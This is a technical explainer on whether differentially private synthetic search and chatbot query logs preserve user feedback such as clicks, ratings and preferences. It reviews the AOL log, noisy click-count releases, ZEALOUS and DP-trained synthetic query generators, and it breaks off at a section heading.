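# Preference and satisfaction signals in differentially private synthetic queries

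## Queries, feedback and differential privacy

A query log records what users typed into a search engine or chatbot. Companies want to use these logs to improve their products, but the logs are full of private information. One option is to replace the real entries with synthetic queries, which are machine-generated search queries or chat instructions. If the generator satisfies differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output, engineers can read and train on the synthetic queries without exposing the people who wrote the originals.

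The logs also contain feedback signals, which indicate what users thought of the answers. A user might click on one result and skip another, rate a reply, choose between two replies, or give up and reword the question. A synthetic query can read exactly like a real one and still have no feedback attached, or have feedback that belongs to another query. Realistic queries are therefore little evidence that the synthetic data preserves the feedback.

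### What a log records, and why developers want it

A search log may contain only a few fields. AOL's *500k User Session Collection* (2006), the description AOL attached to three months of its search data, lists five: an anonymous user number, the query, the time, and, if the user clicked a result, its rank and domain. Of the file's 36.4 million lines, 19.4 million record a click and 16.9 million record a query without one. Newer datasets can contain more. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), the aggregated data that Google began offering to rival search engines in Europe in 2024 also includes how often each result was shown to users, so a buyer can compare a result's clicks with the number of times it was shown.

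Query reformulations also carry information. Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues point out in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* that a search engine can infer that a query is misspelled when it gets few clicks and many reformulations.

Chatbot developers also use feedback to train a reward model, which scores answers. The training data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model on many such pairs, then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

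A developer can pay people to make these comparisons, but paid raters are not the product's users. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) expect contractors who talk to an AI assistant for a research dataset to be more alike, more articulate and more self-censored than the public. Real logs contain users' actual questions and those same users' reactions.

### Why raw logs are a privacy risk

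People type their own names, their friends' names, their illnesses and even their credit card numbers into search engines. In August 2006 AOL published a search log for researchers, replacing the names of some 657,000 users with random numbers. Within days a *New York Times* reporter had traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, whose searches ranged from local landscapers to her friends' diseases.

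More elaborate ways of disguising queries have not worked much better. Korolova and colleagues describe a scheme that replaces each word of a query with a code, which an attacker can reverse by comparing how often each code appears with how often words appear in another log. All such schemes are vulnerable because whoever releases the data cannot know what other data an attacker will have. The argument continues. In 2026, PPC Land reports, Google's parent Alphabet claimed that its security team needed less than two hours to link queries back to named users under the European Commission's draft rules for sharing search data. Alphabet opposed those rules, and the Commission revised its draft before adopting final measures in July, so the claim is best taken as an interested party's test of an early version.

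Feedback needs protection as much as queries do. Gao and Yang (2026) note in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* that a person's judgments of answers can reveal private beliefs and habits. Generating synthetic data does not remove the risk by itself. Language models memorize parts of their training data and can reproduce them, so a synthetic query may be a near-copy of a real one.

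### What differential privacy guarantees

DP is a property of the procedure that produces a release, whatever the release happens to look like. Let M be a randomized algorithm that takes in a dataset and puts out, say, a file of synthetic queries. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

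Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. An attacker who sees the output can therefore learn only a limited amount about whether a given unit was in the data, no matter what else the attacker knows.

The privacy budget, ε, is smaller when privacy is stronger, which usually requires more noise. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and roughly 22,000 at ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues treat values below ten as reasonable and values below one as strong. The defence of values near ten, despite the alarmingly large factor, is that the bound describes a worst case in which an attacker may hold every other record in the dataset, and real attackers usually hold far less. Setting ε = ∞ gives no privacy protection, which makes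 it useful for comparison.

The allowance δ should be well below one divided by the number of users. If δ were about that large, an algorithm could publish the complete history of one randomly chosen user and still satisfy the definition.

The protection that differential privacy gives depends on the unit of privacy, which may be one label (a single judgment), one query, one record, or everything one user contributed. If someone mentions the same bank account number in thirty chats, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each record weakens to about ε = 30 for the thirty together, which is close to no guarantee. A user-level guarantee covers all thirty but requires more noise or more users.

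Narrower privacy units leave some data unprotected by design. Carranza, Kurakin and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Query Generation for Privacy-Preserving Deep Retrieval Systems*, protect the query but treat the documents it leads to as public. A label-level guarantee protects a user's verdict but not the question. Gao and Yang object that many earlier methods for preference data protected either the prompts or the labels, but not both. Two systems with ε = 2 may therefore protect quite different information.

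The standard way to train a model under DP is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which to move the model's parameters to do better on that example), averages the gradients and takes a small step. DP-SGD first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, which limits that example's influence on the model. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped gradients before averaging, which hides the influence that remains. Privacy accounting adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to give the final ε. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise partly cancels, but the noise mostly hides a pattern that appears in only three examples.

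Synthetic data is attractive because anything computed from a DP output alone keeps the same privacy guarantee, a rule called post-processing. A company can fine-tune a language model on its log with DP-SGD, sample as many synthetic queries as it likes and use them in any way, and the original ε still holds. But if the company goes back to the real log to see how users rated answers to similar questions, it uses the private data again, which adds to the privacy loss. In the simplest accounting, the two values of ε add up.

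### What a reward model has to learn

Most work on reward models starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. For a query x,

P(a preferred to b | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))),

where r(x, a) is the reward of answer a to that query. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of about 1.39 gives 80%. Training means choosing r so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible.

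The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so any term in r that depends on the query alone cancels and does not affect the predictions. A developer therefore cannot determine which answer to a query is better from only the query's frequency or topic.

The same point holds without the Bradley–Terry assumption. The probability of a complete log entry splits into three factors:

P(query) × P(answers | query) × P(feedback | query, answers).

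A generator fitted only to queries learns the first factor, and it could do so perfectly without learning anything about the last factor, which is the one a reward model learns.

A small example shows how complete the loss can be. Suppose that half of 1,000 queries are medical and half are about coding, and that every user sees a full answer and a terse one and picks the better. In world A, 80% of medical users prefer full answers and 80% of coders prefer terse ones. In world B, these preferences are reversed.

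| Queries | World A: prefer full | World A: prefer terse | World B: prefer full | World B: prefer terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 medical | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 500 coding | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The queries are identical in both worlds, and the overall preference for full answers is 50% in each. If the company releases the queries in one file and the feedback in another, with nothing to connect them, both files are the same in world A as in world B, so no analysis of them can tell the worlds apart. Neither more data nor a weaker privacy guarantee would help, because the problem remains even without one (ε = ∞).

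A developer who knows which world it is can give 80% of users the style they prefer. A developer who has only the two files can please 50% by picking a single style for everybody, or can guess which world it is and please 20% if the guess is wrong.

Differentially private counts could still distinguish the worlds. Suppose instead that the company publishes the four counts for its world, each with noise added. If each user contributes one record, one user changes one count by one, so at ε = 1 noise that typically shifts a count by one or two is enough for privacy. The worlds differ by 300 in every cell, so the link between query and feedback would easily survive the noise if anyone kept it. A real log has millions of different queries and no tidy pair of answer styles, so most cells would hold a handful of users or none, and the noise would begin to matter there.

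### Four ways to lose the signal

That last difficulty is loss through noise. The data still links queries to feedback, but the randomness that DP requires obscures the link enough that the reward model gets some preferences wrong. Learning from comparisons also adds its own loss from noise, on top of the loss from learning what people ask. More users or a larger ε reduces this loss.

In the two worlds, the release procedure discarded the connection between feedback and its query before any noise was added, so neither more users nor a larger ε can restore it.

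A developer who has synthetic queries but no feedback will naturally turn to hired annotators or a language model to compare answers to the queries. This produces a preference dataset in which every judgment is attached to the right query and answers, but the judgments are those of the annotators or the model, not the original users. The loss of the users' judgments is easy to miss because a reward model trained on such data may work very well. Little is lost in practice if the substitute judge shares the users' tastes, but the developer can't tell from the synthetic queries whether it does.

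Privacy protection can also remove rare queries, along with the feedback on them. AOL's file contains 10.2 million distinct queries among 21 million new searches, so each distinct query appeared only about twice on average. Google's European dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed identical text in the previous 13 months. According to Alphabet's own figures, reported by PPC Land, that rule and a second threshold on views of each result removed 90 to 100% of unique queries but only 30 to 40% of query volume. Those thresholds are not DP, but DP also tends to remove rare queries. Its definition requires the output to look nearly the same with or without any one unit, so a system with a user-level guarantee cannot reliably preserve a preference that only one user ever expressed.

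### Signal that was never in the log

Even before any privacy method is applied, clicks and ratings are imperfect evidence of what people value. A user may click on the top result because it is good or because it is at the top. A query without a click may mean that the results were useless, or that the user read the answer on the results page and left satisfied. A developer cannot distinguish these cases using AOL's file, which records the result a user clicked but not the ones the user passed over, and records a request for the second page of results as a repeat of the same query.

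Explicit ratings come only from people who choose to rate. Feedback in chat logs is often even weaker, since a user's next message may not show what they thought of the last answer. Annotators also disagree, even when they compare answers carefully, because one may care most about accuracy and another about politeness or creativity, as Gao and Yang observe.

Privacy causes none of these losses, and a fair test has to separate them from the losses it does cause. The natural comparison is between a reward model trained on the private release and one trained on the same log at ε = ∞, with the method otherwise unchanged. The difference between the two is the loss due to noise. Measuring the effects of separation, replacement or any filtering of rare queries that both versions share requires a comparison with a reward model trained on the original queries, answers and feedback, still joined together.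 A private method can score higher than training on the real feedback, for example if a stronger outside model writes or judges the answers, but the higher score is not evidence that the method preserved the users' own preferences.

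## Noisy counts of clicks on search results

The most direct way to keep feedback attached to its query is to publish, for each query, how many people clicked on each result. In 2009, Korolova and colleagues showed how to do this under DP by publishing real queries with noisy counts. A developer could then sample an artificial log from those counts. This method is a good first case because anyone can calculate how much of the feedback it preserves.

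They set out to release a query-click graph, a compact summary of a search log. Each query is labeled with the number of times people typed it. Each link from a query to a web page is labeled with the number of users who clicked that page after typing the query, and each link between two queries is labeled with the number of users who reworded one into the other.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm adds Laplace noise, which is symmetrical around zero and has an average size equal to its scale. It has four steps:

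1. Keep only the first d queries and the first d_c clicks of each user.
2. Count how often each query appears, add noise of scale b, and select the query if the total exceeds a threshold K.
3. For each selected query, publish its count with fresh noise of scale b_q.
4. For each of the query's top ten results, publish the number of clicks with noise of scale b_c.

The last step gives up little privacy because anyone can type the query and see the same ten pages. The noise has to hide only how many people clicked. A page that nobody clicked also gets a noisy count, which is sometimes negative, and the publisher can round negative counts up to zero as post-processing.

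Korolova and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, provided that K is at least d, with

ε = d·ln α + d/b_q + d_c/b_c and δ = (d/2)·e^((d − K)/b).

Here α is the larger of e^(1/b) and 1 + 1/(2e^((K − 1)/b) − 1). The three terms of ε account for the privacy loss from selecting the queries, counting them and counting the clicks. At the settings the paper considers, the first term equals d/b. The unit of privacy is the user, since the two logs in the proof differ by all of one person's searches and clicks.

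The algorithm needs δ because it releases only queries that appear in the log. If only one person typed a query, the probability of releasing it without that person's data is zero, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero. The threshold keeps the chance of releasing such a query below δ. With twenty queries per user, ε = ln 10 (about 2.3) for the selection step and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best threshold is 140 and the noise scale is 8.69. The algorithm then almost certainly releases a query that people typed more than 170 times and almost certainly omits one they typed fewer than 110 times.

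The guarantee also assumes that each account belongs to a different person. An attacker who opens enough accounts can type someone else's credit card number from all of them and push its count over the threshold. The paper describes no defence against this.

The algorithm releases only query counts and click counts, not the links between queries, and the paper acknowledges that it does not directly handle reformulations. The one exception is that if a user clicks on a rewording suggested by the search engine, the publisher can count it like a click on a web page. This does not capture rewordings that users type themselves, such as a better question after a bad answer. The paper's closing proposal for a synthetic log would sample each reformulation from a noisy distribution, but the algorithm does not compute that distribution.

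### When noise reverses the order of two results

The following example is illustrative. Suppose the publisher allows 20 clicks per user and adds noise of scale 20 to each click count, so that the click step costs ε = 20/20 = 1. Page A has 60 clicks and page B has 40. The published order is wrong if the noise on B exceeds the noise on A by more than 20. For two independent Laplace variables of the same scale, the chance of this is

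(2 + s)·e^(−s)/4,

where s is the gap in clicks divided by the noise scale. Here s = 1 and the chance is about 28%.

| Clicks on A and B | s | Chance that noise reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.1 | 48% |
| 60 and 40 | 1 | 28% |
| 120 and 80 | 2 | 14% |
| 300 and 200 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 600 and 400 | 10 | 0.014% |

Users prefer A by three to two in every row, so a reward model should learn the same preference from each, but what it learns from the top row would be about as accurate as chance.

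Click counts vary by chance even without privacy protection. A count of N clicks typically varies by about √N, while Laplace noise of scale 20 has a standard deviation of about 28. The privacy noise is therefore the larger source of error until a count reaches around 800 clicks, and it soon becomes negligible beyond that. A query that barely passes a threshold of 140 searches will usually have far fewer than 800 clicks to divide among its ten results, so many of the released queries have an unreliable ranking.

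A reward model can still learn a general pattern, such as a preference for official websites, from the noisy counts for thousands of queries, because the noise on different counts is independent and averages out to zero. But if the model has to learn which page is best for one particular query, the odds in the table apply.

Users also tend to click on whatever is at the top. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) corrects for this by weighting each click in inverse proportion to how likely the user was to notice a result in that position. Suppose that page A was at the top and that users looked at page B's position only half as often. B's 40 clicks then count as 80, which puts B ahead of A. But doubling the count also doubles its noise, and the noise now reverses the corrected order about 34% of the time. The published counts also don't include positions. A buyer can look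 up today's ranking, but it may differ from the one that users saw when they clicked.

### What the experiments measured

Korolova and colleagues tested query selection on a week of logs from a major search engine in October 2007. At ε = ln 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they could publish at most about 0.75% of the distinct queries. These were the most popular queries, so they accounted for 10% to 35% of all searches, depending on how many queries each user could contribute. The share peaked at about 34% with a cap of around 20 queries per user. A higher cap includes more of each user's searches, but the threshold has to rise even faster.

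Stronger privacy removed surprisingly little search volume. With 21 queries per user, lowering ε from 2.3 to 0.7 cut the share of distinct queries kept from 0.10% to 0.03%, but the share of searches they accounted for fell from 33.4% to 27.6%. These values of ε cover only the selection of queries, and releasing the noisy counts uses additional privacy budget.

Keyword generation served as the test of usefulness. In this task, an advertiser starts from a few web pages and wants search terms that lead to similar ones. The method takes random walks through the graph, from queries to clicked pages and back, so it depends on the link between a query and its clicks. The test used a full year of logs, excluding query-page pairs with fewer than ten clicks. The private graph contained 9.85% of the queries and 20.43% of the links in the original.

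| Starting pages | Keywords found, as a share of the number from the original graph |
|---|---|
| Shoe shop | 13.9% to 24.9% |
| Top US universities | 12.9% to 16.1% |
| Depression and suicide | 4.4% to 7.4% |

The range in each row reflects how strictly the method judged relevance. The private graph produced far fewer keywords than the original graph, but they were mostly sound. More than 78% of them also came from the original graph, rising to 99% for depression and suicide.

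This is good evidence about the loss of rare queries but very weak evidence about noise in the clicks. For simplicity, the experiment did not cap the number of clicks per user, and it set the click noise at a scale of only 0.43. By the paper's formula, ε is then about 2.3 if each user contributes a single click in the whole year. For a user with 21 clicks, ε for the click step alone is about 49, and without a cap there is no finite guarantee. The experiment also used the 20 most-clicked pages for each query, although the proof relies on a public list of results. With so little noise, even a lead of one click would be reversed only about 11% of the time. Keyword generation doesn't depend much on the order of the results anyway, since it uses clicks to find related queries, not to identify which page satisfied people best.

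### Why rare queries and rewordings disappear

*Publishing Search Logs* (Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2009) proved that no algorithm can publish useful counts under pure DP, where δ = 0, for items as varied as search queries. A cleverer algorithm therefore cannot avoid both the threshold and the allowance δ.

The proof starts with an algorithm that publishes frequent items at least some of the time. Changing the histories of a few users would turn an item that nobody typed into a frequent one, which the algorithm would then have to publish with some probability c. DP limits how much those few changes can affect any probability, so the algorithm must publish the item with a small probability even when nobody typed it. This is true of every item that nobody typed.

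The paper works through an example with pairs of consecutive queries. If each query has up to three words from a vocabulary of 900,000, there are 5.3 × 10³⁵ possible pairs. The example assumes a million users with ten items each, ε = 1, and a threshold of 50 occurrences for a frequent pair. An algorithm that publishes a frequent pair only 1% of the time must then publish each absent pair with a probability of at least 0.01/e¹⁰, or about one in 2.2 million. On average, it would output more than 10²⁹ pairs that nobody typed. The paper measures an algorithm's error by adding the number of frequent items it leaves out to the number of rare ones it includes, and by that measure publishing nothing is better.

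The theorem applies only when the number of possible items is very large, about 9 × 10¹¹ or more in this example. Single words and clicks on ten known results both fall well below that, and indeed the click step in the 2009 algorithm needs no δ. The obstacle to pure DP is deciding which queries and rewordings to publish. Once a query is in the release, pure DP can protect its click counts.

Götz and colleagues respond to their own negative result with ZEALOUS, an algorithm much like the one Korolova's group developed independently. It takes up to m different items from each user and counts how many users have each item. It deletes items below a first threshold, adds Laplace noise to the remaining counts, deletes items whose noisy counts fall below a second threshold, and publishes what is left. The second threshold hides information that the first one leaks. ZEALOUS guarantees probabilistic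 DP, meaning that the output satisfies the pure definition with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This is somewhat stronger than ordinary (ε, δ)-DP.

ZEALOUS can publish any kind of item, including pairs of consecutive queries from the same session, where rewordings appear. It was tested on a month of searches by 500,000 users.

| Kind of item | Different items in the log | Published with one item per user | Published with 40 items per user |
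|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 3 million | 3,334 | 408 |
| Clicks | about 4.5 million | 2,813 | 246 |
| Pairs of consecutive queries | about 3 million | 331 | 13 |

Letting each user contribute more items worsens the results here, because the noise and the threshold both grow with the contribution limit, and most users do not have 40 items to contribute. The results are worst for query pairs, because even if two people have the same trouble with the same question, they are unlikely to type the same bad query and then the same better one.

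The published pairs were then used for query substitution, in which a search engine learns from users' rewordings how to rephrase a query. The suggestions were about as accurate as those from a log with a simple popularity threshold and no DP, but they covered far fewer queries. A rephrasing such as "cheap" to "discount" may be very common overall but spread across thousands of different query pairs, each too rare to publish. ZEALOUS deletes these pairs before their counts can be combined. An algorithm that counted phrases from the start might keep more of this signal, but it would lose the link between each rewording and its full query.

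### Keeping the log's original form

Noisy counts also remove the connection between one person's searches. Nobody can tell from the release whether the people who clicked on a certain medical page also clicked on a certain forum. Hong, Vaidya and colleagues tried to preserve this connection in *Differentially Private Search Log Sanitization with Optimal Output Utility* (2011) by publishing a log with the same columns as the original: a user number, a query, a clicked page and a count.

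Their method first solves an optimization problem to choose how many times each pair of a query and a page should appear in the output. It then assigns each click a user number at random, in proportion to the original clicks. In their example, one user clicked a car-price site twice and another clicked it five times. If the output is to contain four such clicks, each goes to the first user with probability 2/7 and to the second with probability 5/7. No user is assigned a click on a page they never visited. The output log has no times or result positions, so it still does not show which users reworded which queries.

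The strict privacy conditions require the method to drop every pair that belongs to only one user. In a sample of 2,500 AOL users, that step alone reduced 163,681 different pairs to 6,043. For each remaining user, the chance that their user number appears anywhere in the output must be at most δ, because a log without that user could never produce that number.

This last condition seems to defeat the purpose, because only an empty log satisfies it at a sensible δ. By the usual standard, δ should be well below one divided by the number of users. But any output with even one row contains some user's number, so the users' chances of appearing must add up to at least one. At least one user therefore has a chance of at least one divided by the number of users, which is more than δ allows.

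Hong and colleagues nevertheless report outputs of 7% to 26% of the reduced log, including one of 3,759 clicks at δ = 10⁻⁴. With 1,980 users, that δ would allow only 0.2 users to appear on average, so the reported sizes are hard to reconcile with the stated condition. In their best-looking result, the output usually kept more than 80% of the frequent pairs, but δ was 0.5, which allows a 50% chance of a privacy failure for each user. The step that chooses the counts is also not private unless the publisher adds Laplace noise, which Hong and colleagues describe but did not include in their tests. They identify a real loss in noisy counts but don't show that a private log can avoid it.

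### Private clicks and ranking in recent work

More recent research has mostly moved away from publishing click logs. Some of it, including *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), uses federated learning, in which each user's device learns from its own clicks and sends updates to a shared ranking model. The feedback stays attached to its query because it never leaves the device. But this produces a ranking model and no dataset, so a developer who later wants to train a different reward model has no data for it.

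Other researchers study what privacy costs when the data consists of direct comparisons. A bound in the proof of *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) limits the error in an item's estimated score to a multiple of

√(log n/(np)) + λ·log n/(np),

where n is the number of items, np is roughly the number of comparisons per item, and λ reflects the privacy noise. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data. The second, which is the cost of privacy, shrinks faster as comparisons accumulate. This is the same pattern as in the click example, where the noise dominated for unpopular pages and faded for popular ones.

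Building synthetic records from noisy statistics has also reached practical use. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* (2025) does this for a browser feature that gives advertisers a rough list of a user's interests. It uses four weeks of data from December 2024 and January 2025, with ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) and δ = 10⁻¹⁵. Interests come from a short fixed list, which avoids the enormous variety that Götz's group identified as a problem. The records contain no queries or clicks, so they have no feedback to preserve.

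The largest planned release of click data does not use DP noise. Broadband Breakfast's *EU Forces Google to Share Search Data and Open Android* (2026) reports that Google must begin sharing search data with rivals by January 2027 under a European Commission decision from July 2026. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google must remove user numbers and exact times, and must drop any query that mentions a name or other entity unless more than 50 signed-in users searched for that entity in the previous 13 months. Because the threshold applies to entities rather than the whole query, an unusual question made of common parts can stay in the data.

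These records keep much more feedback than the private query-click graph. Each one links a query to the results Google displayed, their order and what the user did with them. Up to three related queries from one search attempt can stay together, so some reformulations are also kept.

The data has no mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn from it. d'Entremont and colleagues tested it by trying to find 98,501 real people, mostly through events they had attended, and Google checked the suspected matches. They identified about 93 people (0.094%), spending an average of three hours and €105 on each. That is below 0.47%, the rate they had set in advance as an insignificant risk when contracts and audits restrict what recipients can do. Unlike a DP guarantee, which also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, this result applies only to the attacks they tried on the people they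 chose.

According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, chatbots that qualify as search engines may use this richer feedback to improve how they find and rank web pages, but not to train general AI models.

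## Synthetic queries written for real documents

Noisy click counts leave out rare queries because the publisher has to release each query word for word. Carranza and colleagues release no real queries. They keep the documents from a search dataset, use a language model to write a new query for each one, and train a search system on the resulting pairs. Their 2023 results come from language models that are now old, but later work on private queries still builds on their method.

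### How the generator keeps the link

The search system is a retrieval model, which picks a handful of promising documents out of a large collection. It has two encoders, neural networks that turn a query and a document into lists of numbers called embeddings. It returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. The training data was about 533,000 pairs from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of Bing searches, each containing a query and a passage that answers it. The method has three steps:

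1. Fine-tune T5, a language model from Google, with DP to write the query when given the matching document.
2. Give the fine-tuned model every document again and sample a new query for each.
3. Train the retrieval model on the new pairs in the ordinary way, which costs no further privacy because it is post-processing.

The probability of a query-document pair is P(document) × P(query | document). The method copies P(document) from the real data and learns P(query | document) under DP. Each synthetic query therefore comes with a real document, and DP noise can only make the query a poor fit for that document.

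With differential privacy, a synthetic query can fit its document very poorly. One passage lists the cast of a Mickey Mouse television show, and the real query asked for the show's characters. Without privacy, the generator wrote "the Mickey Mouse show cast". At ε = 16 it wrote "what is the most important characters in the series", which would suit many other passages. At ε = 3 it wrote "what is in this code for dfr1", which has nothing to do with the show.

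The privacy guarantee uses δ = 1/(2n), where n is the number of training pairs. This is about one in a million, but δ should be well below 1/n, and here it is only half of 1/n.

### Why direct private training is costly

A developer could skip the generator and train the retrieval model itself with DP-SGD. The difficulty is the contrastive loss that such models use. For pair i in a batch, the loss is

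L_i = −log( e^sim(q_i, d_i) / Σ_j e^sim(q_i, d_j) ),

where sim is the similarity between two embeddings and the sum covers every document in the batch. The loss is small when a query is much closer to its own document than to the others, which serve as wrong answers.

DP-SGD normally relies on each record affecting only its own gradient, so removing one record changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, the clipping length. Under the contrastive loss, removing a pair also removes its document from every other pair's denominator, which changes all the other gradients. At worst, each could reverse direction and so change by 2C. For a batch of B other pairs, the total change could be as large as (2B + 1)C, according to *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026). With B = 32, noise calibrated to this bound is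 65 times as large as in ordinary DP-SGD. Bigger batches usually help private training by diluting the noise, but here the required noise grows with batch size.

Memory is also a problem, because computing each pair's gradient requires a copy of the whole batch. Carranza and colleagues used batches of 32 for direct private training, compared with 1,024 for the generator.

The formula also shows that direct training and synthetic queries offer different protection. A query appears only in its own term of the loss, while its document appears in the denominator of every term in the batch. If direct training treated the documents as public, changing one query would change only one clipped gradient, by at most 2C, whatever the batch size. Standard DP-SGD protects the whole query-document pair, so at the same ε it protects more than the synthetic method does and needs more noise.

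### Results on MS MARCO

Carranza and colleagues trained a separate retrieval model on each dataset and tested it on real queries. Their main measure was NDCG@10, which is higher when the matching document is nearer the top of the first ten results. With one matching document, the score for a query is 1/log₂(1 + rank), so first place scores 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. Recall@10 measures how often the match appears in the top ten.

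| Training | ε | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real queries | ∞ | 0.2525 | 0.4098 |
| Synthetic queries | ∞ | 0.2590 | 0.4192 |
| Synthetic queries | 16 | 0.2027 | 0.3342 |
| Synthetic queries | 8 | 0.1912 | 0.3196 |
| Synthetic queries | 3 | 0.1830 | 0.3108 |
| Real queries, direct private training | 16 | 0.0523 | 0.0862 |
| Real queries, direct private training | 3 | 0.0234 | 0.0388 |

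At ε = 3, synthetic queries kept 72% of the score from real data, compared with 9% for direct private training. Noise lowered the synthetic-query score from 0.2590 to 0.1830, a loss of 0.076. About three-quarters of that loss was already present at ε = 16, so relaxing the guarantee from 3 to 16 recovers only about a quarter of it.

Synthetic queries generated without differential privacy scored 0.0065 higher than the real ones. Carranza and colleagues suggest that the generator cleaned up the data or added knowledge from its original training. However, each score comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance.

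The low scores for direct training reflect the 2023 method, which Carranza and colleagues themselves call naive, more than the limits of direct training. Li and colleagues have since done much better by splitting each batch at random into small groups. Their algorithm compares each pair only with others in its group and clips each group's gradient as a whole. One pair then affects only one clipped gradient, so the bound is 2C regardless of the number of groups. On a dataset of captioned photographs of people, at ε = 10, their model placed the right caption in its top ten for 65.9% of photographs. A model trained with standard DP-SGD did so for 14.2%, slightly below the 15.5% for a model with no training on the private data. Li and colleagues did not test search queries, so it is unknown whether their method would beat synthetic queries on MS MARCO.

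Carranza and colleagues also tested their models on eleven other search datasets without further training. At ε = 16, the model trained on synthetic queries beat direct private training on all eleven. Its average NDCG@10 was 0.367, compared with 0.381 for the non-private model trained on real queries and 0.200 for direct private training. The synthetic-query model thus reached 96% of the non-private model's score on these datasets, but only 80% on MS MARCO. A likely reason is that the noise added for privacy obscures general patterns in which passages answer which questions less than it obscures the particular ways Bing users phrase their searches.

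In a final experiment, the researchers planted pairs containing random ten-digit numbers in the training data and checked whether the generator could reproduce the numbers. Without differential privacy, it leaked 67% of those planted ten times and all of those planted a hundred times. At ε = 16 it leaked none. This is reassuring, particularly since a per-record guarantee of 16 provides almost no protection for a secret that appears a hundred times, but the test covers only the kinds of secrets they planted.

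The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning, so it would offer little protection if the queries were already in T5's original training data. Carranza and colleagues checked samples and found that this data contained exact copies of about 22% of the documents but fewer than 1.9% of the queries.

### The document remains exposed

The released dataset includes the original documents unchanged, each appearing as many times as it did in the original data. The guarantee therefore protects what someone typed but not the fact that a document was chosen.

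This matters little for MS MARCO, whose passages come from public web pages, but it would matter a lot for a click log. Suppose only one person in the log ever clicked on a small support group's page. The release would include that page, with an invented query beside it, but would omit the page if that person's data were absent. No finite ε allows such a difference at a sensible δ. The noisy click release did protect this choice, by adding noise to the clicks on every result it listed.

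The exposed part would also contain much of the users' preference. Suppose two pages both explain how to poach an egg, and 80 users clicked on page A and 20 on page B. The synthetic dataset would contain A 80 times and B 20 times, with similar queries for both. A developer could recover the preference for A from those numbers, but they are the exact counts from the private log. If the publisher removed them by generating one query for each page, the preference would disappear. Even with the counts, a model trained with the contrastive loss would learn little of the preference, because a page that appears more often as the right answer also appears more often among the wrong ones.

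Some companies cannot reuse their real documents because those are private too. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) instead generates a synthetic version of the documents once, at a total ε of 10, and any number of later searches can use it without further privacy loss.

### Realistic queries can be poor training data

Carranza and colleagues also measured how closely the synthetic text resembled the real text, using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that compares two collections of text as a whole. Text from larger versions of T5 scored much higher, but the retrieval models trained on it barely improved.

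| Generator | Parameters | ε | MAUVE | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | 3 | 0.230 | 0.1346 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 3 | 0.297 | 0.1830 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 3 | 0.636 | 0.1833 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 3 | 0.712 | 0.1854 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 16 | 0.372 | 0.2027 |

Going from Base to XL at ε = 3 more than doubled MAUVE but raised NDCG by only 0.0024. A developer who chose a generator by MAUVE would prefer XL at ε = 3 to Base at ε = 16, although Base at ε = 16 produced the better retrieval model.

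Randomly reassigning the synthetic queries to documents would not change their MAUVE score, because the collection of queries would be the same. But a retrieval model trained on the shuffled pairs would learn almost nothing useful.

Later work found a similar gap in other kinds of text. In *ContinuousBench* (2026), models had to learn facts from synthetic text and then answer questions about them. They learned a good deal from non-private synthetic text, but DP text led to much lower accuracy even at ε = 100, while MAUVE stayed relatively high on one of the test sets. *ContinuousBench* acknowledges that MAUVE may be a better guide when a task needs only the general style of the data. The MAUVE score also depends on the embedding model. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) shows that weaker embedding models can inflate the score, and that common ones ignore everything after the first 75 to 256 tokens (word fragments).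 Search queries are usually short enough to avoid this cutoff, but a weak embedding model can still inflate their scores.

A better check, used in *Struct-Bench* (Wang, Reis and colleagues, 2025), measures the similarity between each query and its response, then compares the spread of these similarities in the real and synthetic data. Shuffled queries would fail this test. But a helpful answer and a useless one on the same topic can be equally similar to the question, so passing the test is no evidence that the data preserves what users liked.

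### What counts as a match in MS MARCO

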